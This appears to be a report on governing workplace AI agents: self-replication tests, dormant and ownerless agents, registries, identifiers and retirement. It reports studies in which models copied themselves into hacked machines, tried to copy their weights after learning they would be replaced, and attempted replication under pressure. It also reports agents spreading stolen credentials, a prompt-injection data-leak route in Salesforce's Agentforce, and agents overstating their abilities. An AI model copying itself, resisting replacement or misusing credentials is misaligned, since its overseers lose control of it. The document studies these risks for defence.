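In this incident, OpenAI launched the 1,200 instances itself, in batches, and the group grew as more of them found the message board. The agents spread messages, tools and stolen credentials, but they did not replicate themselves.

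### Tests of self-copying

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete, working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica includes the model's weights (its learned parameters), the application code and the software needed to run them. A help desk agent that uses a commercial model through an API cannot do this, because the provider keeps the weights. It could copy at most its instructions and code, and the provider could still block the copy's access to the model.

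The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses *RepliBench* to test the skills a model would need to copy itself. Its 86 tasks cover obtaining resources, copying model weights out of a secure system, installing a replica on other machines and keeping it running. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 task groups. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had passed 60% by summer 2025. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing replicas and keeping them running. AISI used simplified tasks in controlled settings and thought that models were unlikely to succeed in the real world.

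Success rates on separate tasks overstate an agent's chance of completing the whole process. An agent with an independent 60% chance of completing each of four stages would complete all four only 13% of the time (0.6⁴). AISI therefore uses the tests mainly to rule out replication. A model that fails some of the tasks probably can't replicate, but one that passes them all still might not be able to.

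Newer experiments test the whole process of self-replication. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to break into a test machine and install a working copy of a model there. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of the runs in which it did not refuse, compared with 33% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 6% for Claude Opus 4, which was released nine months before Opus 4.6. If refusals count as failures, the rates fall to 72.5% for Opus 4.6 and 15% for GPT-5.4. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had no access to their own weights, so they copied an open model called Qwen. A smaller Qwen model copied itself in 33% of its runs, and in a separate demonstration it produced a chain of three copies, each made by the one before.

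Air and colleagues gave each target a single, easy flaw and no defences, so these rates do not apply to well-protected networks. In June 2026, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues reported in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that a self-spreading program driven by an AI agent could move through an isolated test network.

On 12 October, Anthropic published self-replication experiments with small models that could run on household devices. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. The open model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in tests from which Anthropic had removed some security barriers. Anthropic forecast that small models could replicate without help by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the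 same rate. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* reports that the experiments did not show AI spreading by itself across real household devices.

These results weaken AISI's 2025 assessment but do not overturn it. Models can now install a working replica on a poorly protected machine, a skill AISI had found to be among their weakest. Keeping replicas running for long periods is harder. Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, identifies lasting access to servers as a major obstacle, partly because renting them usually requires payment and sometimes proof of identity. A researcher quoted there thinks unauthorised copying is more likely inside an AI company, which already has the servers and software to run powerful models.

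Air and colleagues also told their agents to replicate, so their results show that agents can do it but not whether they would try unprompted. They cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which over half of the models tested attempted to replicate under operational pressure, and a 2024 study by Meinke and colleagues in which models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere after learning that they would be replaced. An agent may make such an attempt because copying itself helps with its task, rather than from a wish to survive. In one scenario in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the agent has to keep a service running under changing demand, and starting another copy may be a good way to do that.

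### How self-copying differs from ordinary sprawl

Many controls help against both forgotten subagents and unauthorised copies, including short-lived credentials, limits on network access, a complete list of running instances and the ability to stop a whole tree of agents at once. Registries are less useful against unauthorised copies, because an agent that copies itself without permission has no reason to register the copy.

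The agent's own part in the copying also changes how fast the problem grows. In the earlier repair model, *n*(1 − *cs*) flawed copies remain, where *cs* is the share that the company both finds and fixes. If the copies can replicate and their number doubles before each round of repairs, the number left after one round is

2*n*(1 − *cs*)

This is smaller than *n* only if *cs* is greater than one half. Removing 40% of ordinary copies reduces their number, but if the copies double between rounds, the company ends each round with 20% more than before. Gulf News reports that copies on household devices might take days to double. Some would be on other people's machines, where the company has no right to delete anything.

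Leading AI companies have nevertheless given replication a smaller role in their safety rules. Air and colleagues report that OpenAI no longer makes a model's release depend on replication, and that Anthropic has removed it from the thresholds for one of its stricter sets of safeguards. Because measured success rates have risen quickly, developers that hold the weights of powerful models should keep testing for replication and treat it as a separate risk from sprawl.

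A company whose agents use a commercial model through an API has more reason to worry about subagents and leftover tasks, which it can control through permissions, expiry dates and spending limits. If a company runs an open model on its own servers, its agents may be able to reach the weights. It should block the agents from reading the weight files and from connecting to machines they do not need.

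## Dormant and ownerless agents

An agent can outlive its purpose without copying itself if it stays published after people stop needing it. The help desk agent, for instance, might begin as a three-month pilot. The pilot ends in March and the support team goes back to its old search page, but nobody is responsible for unpublishing the agent. In June its maker moves to the finance department, and in October she leaves the company. Employees can still call the agent, and it is still connected to the customer database.

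This agent became dormant in the spring. When it became ownerless depends on the definition. Microsoft counts an agent as orphaned when its owner leaves or changes roles, which would put the date in June. The maker could still have answered questions from the finance department that summer, but looking after the agent was no longer part of her job.

Many companies use a joiner–mover–leaver process to grant and remove access as employees arrive, change jobs and leave. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), companies create agents and other non-human accounts outside this process, give them permanent permissions and never recheck those permissions. If an employee who built an agent with access to a customer database left, the process would therefore end her access without prompting anyone to review the agent's.

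Dormant and ownerless agents need different treatment, because switching off a busy agent disrupts people's work.

| | Someone owns it | Nobody owns it |
|---|---|---|
| People use it | Ordinary oversight is enough | It needs a new owner quickly |
| Nobody uses it | The owner can say whether to keep it | Administrators can block it and wait to see if anyone objects |

### What goes wrong

An agent's instructions and data go out of date. Suppose the help desk agent's instructions give customers 60 days to return a product, and the company shortens this to 30. A busy agent with no owner will keep promising 60 days. If the agent is dormant, the mistake harms nobody until someone starts using it again.

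Microsoft warns that ownerless agents bypass normal review cycles and that a forgotten tool may still run with its maker's permissions. If the database team later adds customers' bank details to a table an ownerless agent can read, nobody will ask whether the agent should see them.

Alerts about an ownerless agent may reach nobody. If the platform emails the maker that it is about to replace the agent's model, the message goes to a closed mailbox, and the new version goes into service without anyone testing it.

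### An expired domain at Salesforce

Agents can also depend on outside resources that somebody has to renew, such as web domains. If a company lets a domain expire, a stranger can register it and receive whatever agents still send to it.

Researchers at Noma Security found an expired domain of this kind in 2025 while testing Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* describes how an attacker could have registered the domain and used it to collect customer data, but does not report that anyone did. Salesforce Ben, a news site about Salesforce products, quotes Noma as saying that the domain was still on an approved list while it was for sale.

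The lifecycle failure was that Salesforce kept the domain on its approved list after the registration expired. A customer could have managed its own agents perfectly and still been exposed, because Salesforce controlled the list.

Salesforce regained control of the domain and stopped agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* dates the first report to Salesforce to 28 July 2025 and the new control to 8 September. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* explains that the control requires administrators to list every outside domain their agents need. If a supplier on a customer's list goes out of business and its domain lapses, the same vulnerability can recur, so each entry needs an owner and a review date.

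### Finding dormant agents

Microsoft's February 2026 post includes queries for published agents that nobody has used for 30 days, drafts that nobody has changed for 30 days, unused actions, and dormant connections that rely on the maker's credentials.

A 30-day limit raises false alarms about seasonal agents. Suppose the finance department uses an agent every day from 2 to 20 January to prepare year-end reports. The agent passes the 30-day limit on 19 February and looks dormant until the following January. If administrators delete every agent listed as dormant in July, the finance team will discover the loss in January, when it next needs the agent. The administrators may not be able to see that the agent was used in January, because Microsoft's usage report for Microsoft 365 Copilot agents covers only the last 7 or 30 days.

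It is better to keep the short limit, record when people expect to use each agent, and ask the owner before blocking an agent. A 400-day limit would avoid blocking the finance agent, but it would leave an abandoned pilot callable for more than a year.

Automated calls can make an unused agent look active. Suppose a scheduled job calls the help desk agent every night for a summary of open tickets and saves it in a folder that nobody opens. Any review that counts calls will treat the agent as active. To find such cases, the company has to separate calls by people from calls by programs, and then check whether anyone uses what the programs collect.

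Some tests for dormant agents don't measure use. Maester's *Test-MtAIAgentDormant*, part of a tool for checking Microsoft security settings, flags published Copilot Studio agents that nobody has modified or republished within 180 days. It would flag an unchanged agent with hundreds of daily users but miss an unused one whose maker fixed a typo last month. The test is therefore better at finding neglected agents than dormant ones. This may be because the table of agent records that Microsoft provides for such searches has columns for the dates of creation, last change and last publication, but none for last use.

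Security teams can also watch for dormant agents that become active, because an attacker may have found them. A community query, KQL Search's *Copilot Studio*, looks for agents and connectors that come back into use after at least a week of inactivity. It searches only the previous 60 days for earlier activity, so it misses agents that have been inactive for longer. It would also flag a seasonal agent that returns after a shorter break.

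### Finding ownerless agents

The web page *AI Agents* reproduces Microsoft's query for ownerless agents. The query lists every enabled account in the company, takes the latest record of each agent, and discards deleted agents. It then reports every remaining agent whose owner has no enabled account.

The query misses owners who change jobs within the company. The help desk agent's maker kept an enabled account until October, so the query would not have reported the agent in June, even though it was already an orphan by Microsoft's own definition. A company can catch such cases by comparing each owner's current department with their department when they took on the agent.

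The query may also wrongly report agents that have several owners. Microsoft describes the owner column as text containing all the owners' account names, but the query compares the whole entry with single accounts. If an entry contains two names, it will match neither account, and the query will report the agent even if both owners still work at the organization.

*AI Agents* suggests exclusions to reduce false alarms. Some are reasonable. For example, a developer may build a test agent under a temporary account and close the account when the test ends. But the page also suggests excluding agents whose owners lost their accounts in a bulk deletion. After a round of layoffs, that would hide the agents the company needs to find.

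Another community query, KQL Search's *Orphaned Security Agent Detection*, reports published agents whose owner no longer appears in the staff directory. It skips agents with no recorded owner, which are the clearest cases, and misses agents whose owner's account is disabled but still in the directory.

A search that finds no ownerless agents can also be misleading. Microsoft notes that its table stays empty if the company has not set up the services that fill it, so a team should check that the table contains any agents at all. Microsoft's newer instructions use a table with a different name, so the team should also check that its saved queries still work.

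### Passing an agent to a new owner

Microsoft offers administrators a rule for reassigning ownerless agents in bulk. The rule finds agents without a valid owner and, after an administrator reviews the list, reassigns each one to the former owner's manager, as listed in the company directory. Microsoft says the rule works only for agents that employees made with Agent Builder, the simpler tool inside Microsoft 365 Copilot. It would not cover the help desk agent, which was made with Copilot Studio.

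Administrators can still reassign the help desk agent individually, either in the Microsoft 365 admin centre or through a programming interface that became generally available on 19 March 2026. If they use the interface, the new owner must have a Copilot Studio licence and be a member of the environment where the agent runs. Any co-owners keep their access.

The main objection to automatic transfer is that the new owner may know nothing about the agent. A manager might receive 30 agents after a reorganisation and not know what half of them do. None of the steps Microsoft describes checks whether the new owner understands the agent or wants it. After the transfer, the agent will no longer appear in a search for ownerless agents, even if nobody is looking after it.

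A nominal owner is still better than none, because alerts reach somebody with the right to edit or delete the agent. The manager probably also knows whether the team still does the work the agent was supposed to help with. But the company may treat the transfer as the end of the problem. It could instead make the transfer provisional, and block the agent after 30 days unless the new owner has written down what it is for, who uses it and which systems it can reach. The new owner should also check whether any tool still runs on the former owner's credentials.

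When an administrator reassigns an agent in the admin centre, Microsoft removes all of the previous owner's access, including the right to view the agent. An employee who is changing jobs should therefore explain the agent to the successor before the transfer, while both can still view it. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), which proposes rules for governing the identities of AI systems, treats a change of owner as an event that the company must manage and record. If managers add agents to the checklist for departing employees, the handover can happen before the agent becomes ownerless.

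### Expiry dates and compulsory renewal

With a fixed expiry date, the platform switches the agent off on a date its maker chose in advance. Under compulsory renewal, the owner must regularly confirm that people still need the agent, and the platform suspends it if nobody answers. Either way, the agent stops if everyone forgets about it. With an ordinary reminder email, the agent keeps running if the recipient ignores the message.

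An expiry date suits a pilot, which has a planned end. It would have stopped the help desk agent in March. But if the pilot had succeeded, it could have cut off the support team during a working day. Renewal is better for agents in long-term use. It also exposes ownerless agents without anyone having to search the staff directory, because nobody answers the renewal request.

When an agent misses its renewal, the platform should suspend it rather than delete it, so that a finance team, for example, can recover its year-end agent in January. Surapani and colleagues recommend separate suspended and retired states for agents' credentials, partly to preserve the records.

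The weakness of renewal is that busy owners may approve every request without checking. Suppose the owner must renew every *T* months, and wrongly renews an agent that nobody needs with probability *r* each time. If people can stop needing an agent at any point between two renewals, the average time it stays available afterwards is

*T*/2 + *T* × *r*/(1 − *r*)

The first term is the average wait for the next renewal, and the second is the time that wrong approvals add. With yearly renewal and careful owners who wrongly approve unneeded agents 10% of the time, an unneeded agent stays available for about 7.3 months on average. With quarterly renewal and careless owners who wrongly approve them 50% of the time, the average is 4.5 months. Quarterly renewal keeps the average shorter unless the extra requests lead owners to wrongly approve more than about two thirds of unneeded agents.

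Frequent renewal also takes more staff time. If a company has 400 agents and each renewal takes 15 minutes, yearly renewal takes 100 hours a year and quarterly renewal takes 400. A company can limit quarterly renewal to agents that read customer records or pay refunds. It should also require an extra renewal whenever an agent's owner changes jobs or somebody gives the agent a new tool.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends giving agents credentials that last only minutes and reviewing their access on the same schedule as employees' access. Short-lived credentials limit what a thief can do with them, but a dormant agent keeps its access if the system issues a new credential whenever the agent requests one. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, argues that systems should renew tokens only when the context allows, and should check whether a token should still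 be in use as well as whether it is valid. A company could do this by refusing new credentials to any agent whose owner has missed a renewal.

### How common they are

There appears to be no independent estimate of the share of workplace agents that are dormant or ownerless. Token Security, which sells agent security software, gives the most specific published figure in *The Agentic Pulse*. It claims that 65.4% of agentic chatbots have never been used but still have active access. The company uses "agentic chatbots" to mean chatbots that users have connected to company systems or data, such as custom GPTs and Microsoft Copilot agents.

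The data apparently comes from Token Security's customers, but the report does not give the number of customers, the number of chatbots or the dates. Companies that buy such software may also differ from others. Even if the figure is accurate, it does not measure dormancy, because it counts a chatbot made yesterday and not yet tried but leaves out one that a team used for a year and then abandoned. The report adds that some of the inactive chatbots have no owner, but does not say how many. *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*, Help Net Security's interview with Token Security's chief executive, repeats the 65.4% figure with no further detail about the sample.

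In a January 2026 online survey of 418 IT and security professionals, only 21% said their organization had a formal process for decommissioning agents (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). Token Security paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The result makes forgotten agents plausible, but a company without a formal process may still remove its old agents, and one with a process may not follow it.

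Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports another survey, in which 15% of organisations were unsure who is responsible when an agent does something unintended. Some also said that nobody is clearly responsible for how agents get access to systems. These answers concern responsibility in general, so they do not show that 15% of agents lack an owner.

A company can estimate how many of its agents are dormant by running the queries and then checking two samples by hand. Suppose it has 400 agents and the queries flag 100 of them as dormant. Staff check 25 of the flagged agents and find that 20 (80%) are out of use. They also check 30 of the 300 unflagged agents and find that three (10%) are too. The estimate is 80 + 30, or about 110 dormant agents. Samples this small give only a rough answer, but without the second one the company would not know that its queries miss some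 dormant agents.

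## Inventories, registries and agent identities

The estimate of 110 dormant agents assumed that the company knew it had 400 agents. Many companies would struggle to count their agents.

### What companies know about their own agents

IBM, which sells software for managing agents, reports that only 18% of organisations keep a current and complete inventory of their AI agents. It credits the figure to its own research institute but gives no sample, date or question wording. Dubai Future Foundation's *AI in Motion* (2026), a report produced with IBM, gives the same percentage for organisations with "a complete AI inventory". If both figures come from the same survey question, it may have been about AI systems in general rather than agents. IBM (2026) describes a survey of 2,000 senior technology executives, carried out between January and April, but IBM does not mention it on the page with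 the 18% figure.

In March 2026, SAP LeanIX, which makes software for mapping a company's IT systems, surveyed 228 enterprise architects and IT decision-makers online. All came from its customers, and 70% were from companies in Europe. It found that 49% had visibility, "even if only partial", into the agents in use or into the AI features of their existing applications. Its parent company, SAP, which sells a product for discovering and governing agents, later described this as fewer than half having visibility into an inventory of agents. That description omits that partial visibility counted and that, apparently, visibility into AI features alone was also enough.

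The two results are compatible, since far more companies will have a partial view than a complete list. Neither figure measures what share of its agents a typical company has found. The LeanIX survey may understate what companies know. Architects help manage agents at only 34% of the companies surveyed, so another team could have a list that the architects have never seen.

Other answers suggest that many companies have rules for agents but can't track agents' progress through approval. Prior review was the most common restriction on agents, reported by 72% of respondents, yet only a third could say where agents stood in their company's approval process.

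The most widely repeated forecast of agent numbers comes from Gartner, a research and advisory company, which expects the average Fortune 500 company to have more than 150,000 agents in use by 2028. IBM and SAP both repeat this on pages that promote their own products, without giving Gartner's method or its definition of an agent. The definition matters because a company with 50,000 employees would need three agents per employee to reach 150,000, which is plausible if every personal assistant counts but hard to believe if only shared agents like the help desk agent do. IBM also cites a 2026 Salesforce report in which the average organisation used about 12 agents. The two figures describe different groups of companies and may count different things as agents.

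Gartner also reports that only 13% of organisations believe they have the right governance for agents, though this measures their confidence rather than their actual control. Gartner analyst Max Goss warns that companies that respond by blocking agents may push employees towards unapproved tools. The official list would then include fewer agents, even though the same number were in use.

### Three tools that do different jobs

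An inventory is a list of the agents a company has found. A registry records agents and their versions, and can control which of them people or other agents may find or run. An identity connects an action to the agent or instance that carried it out. Vendors often combine these in one product, but a company can have any one of them without the others.

| Tool | What it tells the company | What it misses on its own |
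|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Which agents exist, as far as anyone has found | Whether anyone approved them, and what each one did |
| Registry | Which versions people have approved for use | Agents that nobody registered |
| Identity | Which agent made a request | Which instructions the agent had at the time |

Suppose something exported 3,000 records from the customer database at two in the morning. If every agent has its own identity, the log shows that it was the help desk agent. The registry then shows that version 12 was in use, who owns it and which tools it had. The inventory shows which other agents connect to the same database and might do the same.

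Without separate identities, the log might show only a key that five agents share. Without a registry, the security team would know which agent ran the export but not what had changed since it last worked properly. Without an inventory, an unregistered agent could repeat the export the following night.

### How an inventory finds agents

SAP's *Optimizing IT spending through application rationalization* (2025) describes two ways to add agent records to LeanIX. A developer's program can send it an agent card, a machine-readable description of an agent in the format defined by the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol. LeanIX can also import records from registries that SAP and other companies run. Both methods work only if someone has already described the agent, so neither will find an agent that an employee has built on a personal account.

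Even official agents can be missing from an inventory. An SAP support note covers cases where the LeanIX discovery inbox shows only some of the expected SAP agents, or none.

IBM recommends scanning cloud systems and programming interfaces continuously instead of relying on a single audit. This can find agents that nobody declared, as long as they run on systems the company can scan. Credential records and database logs can also reveal these agents, because an agent usually has to connect to other systems to do anything useful inside the company.

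A company can compare two such searches to estimate how many agents it has missed. Suppose a scan of its agent platforms finds 300 agents, and a separate search of access logs finds 200, including 150 that the scan also found. The scan therefore caught 75% of the agents in the logs. If it caught the same share of all agents, the company has 300/0.75 = 400 agents. The two searches together found 350, so about 50 remain unknown.

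This method, which biologists use to count wild animals, assumes that the searches are independent. If both searches tend to miss the same agents, such as those on personal accounts, the true total is higher than 400. The estimate is still more informative than knowing only whether the company has an inventory. The company can also use the method to estimate *c*, which in the earlier repair model is the share of copies it knows about, though copies may be harder to find than other agents.

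### What a registry record should contain

The following invented record describes version 12 of the help desk agent.

| Field | Entry | What the company can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | HD-017 | Match the record to entries in access logs |
| Owner | Head of support operations | Send alerts and renewal requests to the right person |
| Model | GPT-5.5, release of 23 April 2026 | Find every agent affected when a provider retires a model |
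| Instructions | Version 12 | See exactly which text a reviewer approved |
| Tools | Customer database connector 2.3 (read only), ticket system 5.1 | Find every agent that uses a flawed connector |
| Parent version | HD-017, version 11 | Trace faults that the agent inherited |
| Test result | 47 of 50 tasks passed on 3 September 2026 | Decide whether the test is still recent and relevant |
| State | Published | Hide or block versions that are not ready or no longer safe |

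The parent field is the easiest to leave out, because the agent works without it. Suppose a sentence added in version 9 of HD-017 causes the agent to give out customers' phone numbers. The support team removes the sentence in version 12, but the sales department has already copied version 11. If the sales agent's record lists HD-017 version 11 as its parent, a search for descendants of versions 9 to 11 will find it. Without that entry, the company would have to compare the text of all its agents, as stores do when they look for clones.

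An agent's record may need to name more than one parent. If a maker takes instructions from the help desk agent and tool settings from a finance agent, the record should name both. The company also needs to keep the records of retired versions, because it can't trace an agent's origins past a deleted record.

Kang and Wang publish a sample record from the registry they built on AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents. It includes the model, four tools, the latest test scores, the date of the last test and the agent's state. It does not include an owner or a version of the instructions, although their design lists the owner among the details a record should hold. The record's lineage fields identify the version this one replaced and the version that replaced it. A copy made for another department replaces nothing, so these fields would not connect it to the original.

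The sample record also shows why exact model names matter. It identifies the agent's model as Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the list of agents in the same paper puts that agent under Sonnet 4. The list may use a short form, but these are different models, so a company searching for agents that run on one of them could miss this agent or include it by mistake.

### Test results as a condition for each change of state

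Most registries record decisions made elsewhere, but in Kang and Wang's design, a version cannot move to the next state until the registry holds evidence that it qualifies.

| Change of state | Condition |
|---|---|
| Draft to approved | The version passes every threshold in its first tests |
| Approved to published | It keeps passing over several rounds, and a person signs off |
| Published to deprecated | Its scores fall too low, its last test is too old, or a newer version passes |
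| Deprecated to published | It passes all the tests again and gets new approval |
| Deprecated to retired | A grace period has ended, its users have moved and nobody calls it |
| Published to draft | A critical failure, such as a data breach, forces an emergency withdrawal |

Suppose the support team wants to release version 13 of the help desk agent. The team first registers it as a draft, which keeps it out of search results. The draft must then score at least 0.90 for correctness and for accurate use of tools, 0.80 for faithfulness and 0.70 for helpfulness. It must also answer within 15 seconds and produce harmful output no more than 5% of the time. If it passes, it becomes available for limited trials. After further rounds of tests and a manager's approval, the registry publishes version 13 and marks version 12 as deprecated. In Kang and Wang's example, a deprecated version has 30 days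 before retirement, and the registry keeps the version's test history for auditors.

A new version must also beat the old one on an overall quality score, a weighted average of six measures. The separate thresholds are necessary because an average can hide a serious weakness. Performance in longer conversations makes up only 10% of the score. Nova Pro, the Amazon model behind the agent that scored 0.22 in longer conversations, still got 0.859 overall, because that result could lower its overall score by at most 0.078 points. The threshold for helpfulness in longer conversations kept the Nova Pro agents from being published.

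### How far the AgentCore evidence goes

Kang and Wang tested the design on six agents that answered human resources questions, using three models and hosting each in two ways. In the first round, they gave each agent five prompts and tools that drew on invented data. They describe the work as a check of the architecture, not as statistically significant evidence.

The test covered registration and promotion better than demotion and retirement. Kang and Wang changed the dates on some records to confirm that the system would flag old test results. They also simulated a demotion, but no published agent was actually demoted or retired. The design is therefore untested at the stage where forgotten agents cause the most trouble.

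Its results also contain two inconsistencies. One agent passed the first round with a correctness score of 0.80, below the 0.90 threshold. In the description of the states, people can find deprecated agents, with a warning, but in the account of the search test, those agents are excluded from the results. A company would have to decide between the two before using the design, since showing a warning affects the people who depend on an agent very differently from hiding the agent.

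Five prompts are also too few for the thresholds. If each answer is scored right or wrong, an agent needs all five right to reach 0.90. An agent that is right only 80% of the time would manage this in about 33% of attempts (0.8^5). With 50 prompts, it would need at least 45 right answers and would get them in only about 5% of attempts.

More tests would not cost much. Kang and Wang put the cost of testing at $2.10 per agent per month to run five prompts four times a month, with a model judging the answers. At the same rate, fifty prompts would cost about $21 per agent, or $8,400 a month for 400 agents. These figures exclude the time of the people who write the tests and approve each release, which is probably the larger expense.

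Kang and Wang argue that the pattern would work on other platforms, and list equivalent parts in Microsoft Azure and open-source software. They built it only on AWS, with a single registry, and leave the problem of several connected registries to future work. Many companies already have that problem. If the help desk agent runs in Copilot Studio and the finance agent on AWS, one registry can control both only if each platform accepts the registry's decisions.

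To use this system, each AWS customer would have to write and maintain the small programs around AWS's registry that read the scores and change the states. The preview that AWS announced in April had no published or retired status, so the customer would also have to record those states itself.

As with AWS's own statuses, hiding a version from search does not stop it from running, so an agent that already has the address of version 12 may keep calling it. To enforce the decision, the company has to make the platform or the tools check the registry before accepting a request.

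### Signed manifests and a permanent history

A company's own registry covers only the agents the company runs. AgentHub, the design by Pautsch and colleagues, is for agents that strangers share with one another, whose users have no reason to trust the publisher's description.

Each version of an agent in AgentHub has a manifest, a structured file that describes what the agent can do, which permissions it needs and what it depends on. The registry calculates a hash of the manifest, a short code that changes if anybody alters the text, and stores it with the manifest. A user who downloads the manifest can recalculate the hash and, if the two hashes match, know that the manifest is the same as the one in the registry. The publisher's signature on the hash would show who issued the manifest.

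The dependency list is modeled on a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a program. The help desk agent's list would name its model, its database connector and any other agents it calls. Pautsch and colleagues compare the permissions in a manifest to those an Android app must declare. With the permissions declared, a program could flag an agent that asks for more access than its job requires.

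A matching hash proves only that the manifest is unchanged. The manifest may have been wrong from the start, and a commercial model behind the agent can change while its name in the manifest stays the same.

Pautsch and colleagues also propose that AgentHub record whether each agent is active, deprecated, rotated, retired or revoked, with a date and a reason. The difference between retired and revoked matters to anyone who has a copy of the agent. The copy may still be fine if the publisher retired the original because few people used it, but the copy's owner should stop using it immediately if somebody revoked the original because it leaked data.

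The registry adds each change of state to a permanent log instead of overwriting the previous entry. If a publisher deprecates an agent in March, restores it in April and revokes it in May, all three entries remain. By default, the registry would not supply a retired or revoked version to anyone who asks for the agent by name.

Pautsch and colleagues do not settle who would have the authority to revoke another person's agent, and mirrors, which are copies of the registry on other sites, might keep offering a revoked version until they update. It is also hard to decide when two agents are the same. A hash identifies exact duplicates, but a copy with one changed comma has a different hash, and agents with identical manifests may still behave differently.

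So far, Pautsch and colleagues have tested only search. They set up eight agents in four pairs with overlapping skills, and wrote 24 requests that each had one best match. A search that combined keywords with meaning ranked the right agent first for 83% of requests and in the top three for 96%, in about half a second. When the system also interviewed the leading candidates, the top-three figure rose to 99%, but the first-place figure fell to 74% and each request took 101 seconds. Some agents exaggerated their abilities, which is a reason to rely on test records rather than agents' descriptions of themselves.

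These results don't show whether signatures, dependency lists or lifecycle states would make shared agents safer. Pautsch and colleagues planned to test them later in 2026.

### Identifiers for agents and for instances

An agent identifier names the agent as a whole, while an instance identifier names a single instance. If the company runs 50 instances of the help desk agent and one sends a customer a false refund notice, an agent identifier only narrows the search to the help desk agent. With an instance identifier, the company can find the conversation, along with the instance's memory and the messages it had received.

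Chan, Kolt and colleagues proposed identifiers for individual instances in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), which Staufer and colleagues draw on for the AI Agent Index. For a workplace agent, the most useful log entry would include the agent, its version, the instance and the person or program that made the request. The version is necessary because an agent may keep the same identity through many configuration changes, as in Microsoft's Foundry.

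Agents are much harder to identify from outside the company that runs them. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the 30 agents they studied published both a stable name for their web requests and the network addresses the requests came from. Six of the 30 presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. A name alone is weak evidence, because any program can send the same text.

ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 agents that digitally signed its requests. Websites could check each signature against a public key from OpenAI. A valid signature shows that the request came from ChatGPT Agent, but not who was using it or whether the action was a good idea.

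Websites have begun to object to agents that don't identify themselves. Amazon, for example, threatened the AI company Perplexity with legal action over its Comet browser agent. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for a user works like a human assistant. People get even less information than websites do, since 21 of the 30 agents had no documented practice of telling anyone by default that they were AI.

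Better identification of agents reduces their users' privacy. Suppose an employee uses a personal agent to book a clinic appointment, contact a divorce lawyer and look for another job. If the agent shows the same identifier each time, the three websites can compare records and learn that one person did all of this. They may also be able to work out who that person is.

Giving each instance a new identifier makes this kind of tracking harder. But incident investigators must be able to connect an instance with its owner, so the provider has to keep a record of which identifier belonged to whom. A thief or a court order could expose that record. Inside a company, detailed logs of the help desk agent would also show which employees asked about sick leave or harassment complaints.

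These burdens are easiest to justify when an agent pays money, changes records or contacts people on somebody's behalf. For an agent that only reads public web pages, a signature from the provider with no personal identifier would usually be enough. If a company needs instance records, it can limit who may look up the person behind an identifier and delete the link between the two after a fixed period.

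### Copies that never register

No identifier scheme covers a copy whose maker doesn't take part. Someone who uses the help desk agent's instructions to rebuild it on another platform doesn't need to record the copy in the original's registry, and an attacker has good reason not to.

A company can still require registration for access to something the copy needs. If the customer database accepts requests only from registered agents with their own credentials, an unregistered copy can run but cannot read customer records. This works better than asking makers to register their agents, because an honest maker who forgets will notice that the agent doesn't work.

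The method fails in two situations. A copy that needs nothing from the company, such as one that gives customers false advice under the company's name, is never checked. A copy that has obtained the original's credential passes the check, because a credential shows only that its holder has the right key. The database log would then attribute the copy's actions to the original agent. Requests from an unfamiliar network address or at unusual hours may reveal the second user, which is another reason to limit each credential to a single agent.

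### What the public can learn about deployed agents

The public cannot see any company's internal registry. The nearest equivalent is the AI Agent Index, in which Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 kinds of information about each of 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. They chose the agents from 95 candidates. Each had to be able to act with some independence, be usable without programming, and either be widely used or come from a major developer.

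The Index relies on public documents, and the researchers did not test the agents themselves. They invited the developers to correct the entries but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. Of the 1,350 entries, 227 are blank because the researchers found no information. The gaps are worst for safety and social impact, where 135 of 240 entries are blank. A blank means that a developer has published nothing, though it may still have done the work privately.

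The Index records the months of an agent's first release and latest update, but has no field for the changes in between. The entry for Claude Code, for example, gives two release dates in 2025. According to the entry, users can choose any Claude model, and the default depends on their subscription. A reader could not tell from this which model a particular user's agent ran on in October.

The Index has no field for retirement either. The closest field, on emergency stops, covers whether a user can halt an agent while it is working. Developers of 20 of the agents document a way to do this. On some business platforms, the only options are to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment.

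Comparing the Index with its 2024 edition does not fill the gap. That edition covered 67 agents and used different inclusion rules. According to the AI Agent Index website, only nine fields stayed the same between the two editions. If an agent appears only in the 2024 edition, its developer may have shut it down, or it may not have met the new criteria.

The Index also covers products rather than the agents that customers build with them. Its entry for Copilot Studio describes the most capable agent that a customer could readily set up there. The help desk agent and its copies have no entries. A customer who receives a wrong answer from the agent would have to ask the company which version gave it, and the company could answer only if it had kept its own records.

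## How an agent is retired

Suppose the company buys a new support system and decides to retire the help desk agent. If an administrator only deletes the agent, its database access, scheduled jobs and unfinished refunds might remain. An orderly retirement has ten steps.

| Step | If the company skips it | If the company does it too early |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decide and announce | Users lose the agent without warning | Users look for unapproved tools because the replacement isn't ready |
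| 2. Find dependent users and systems | A program that calls the agent fails | New dependents appear before the shutdown |
| 3. Stop new work | The list of open tasks never gets shorter | Customers have nowhere to send requests |
| 4. Quarantine the agent | A mistaken retirement is hard to undo | Many tasks stop halfway |
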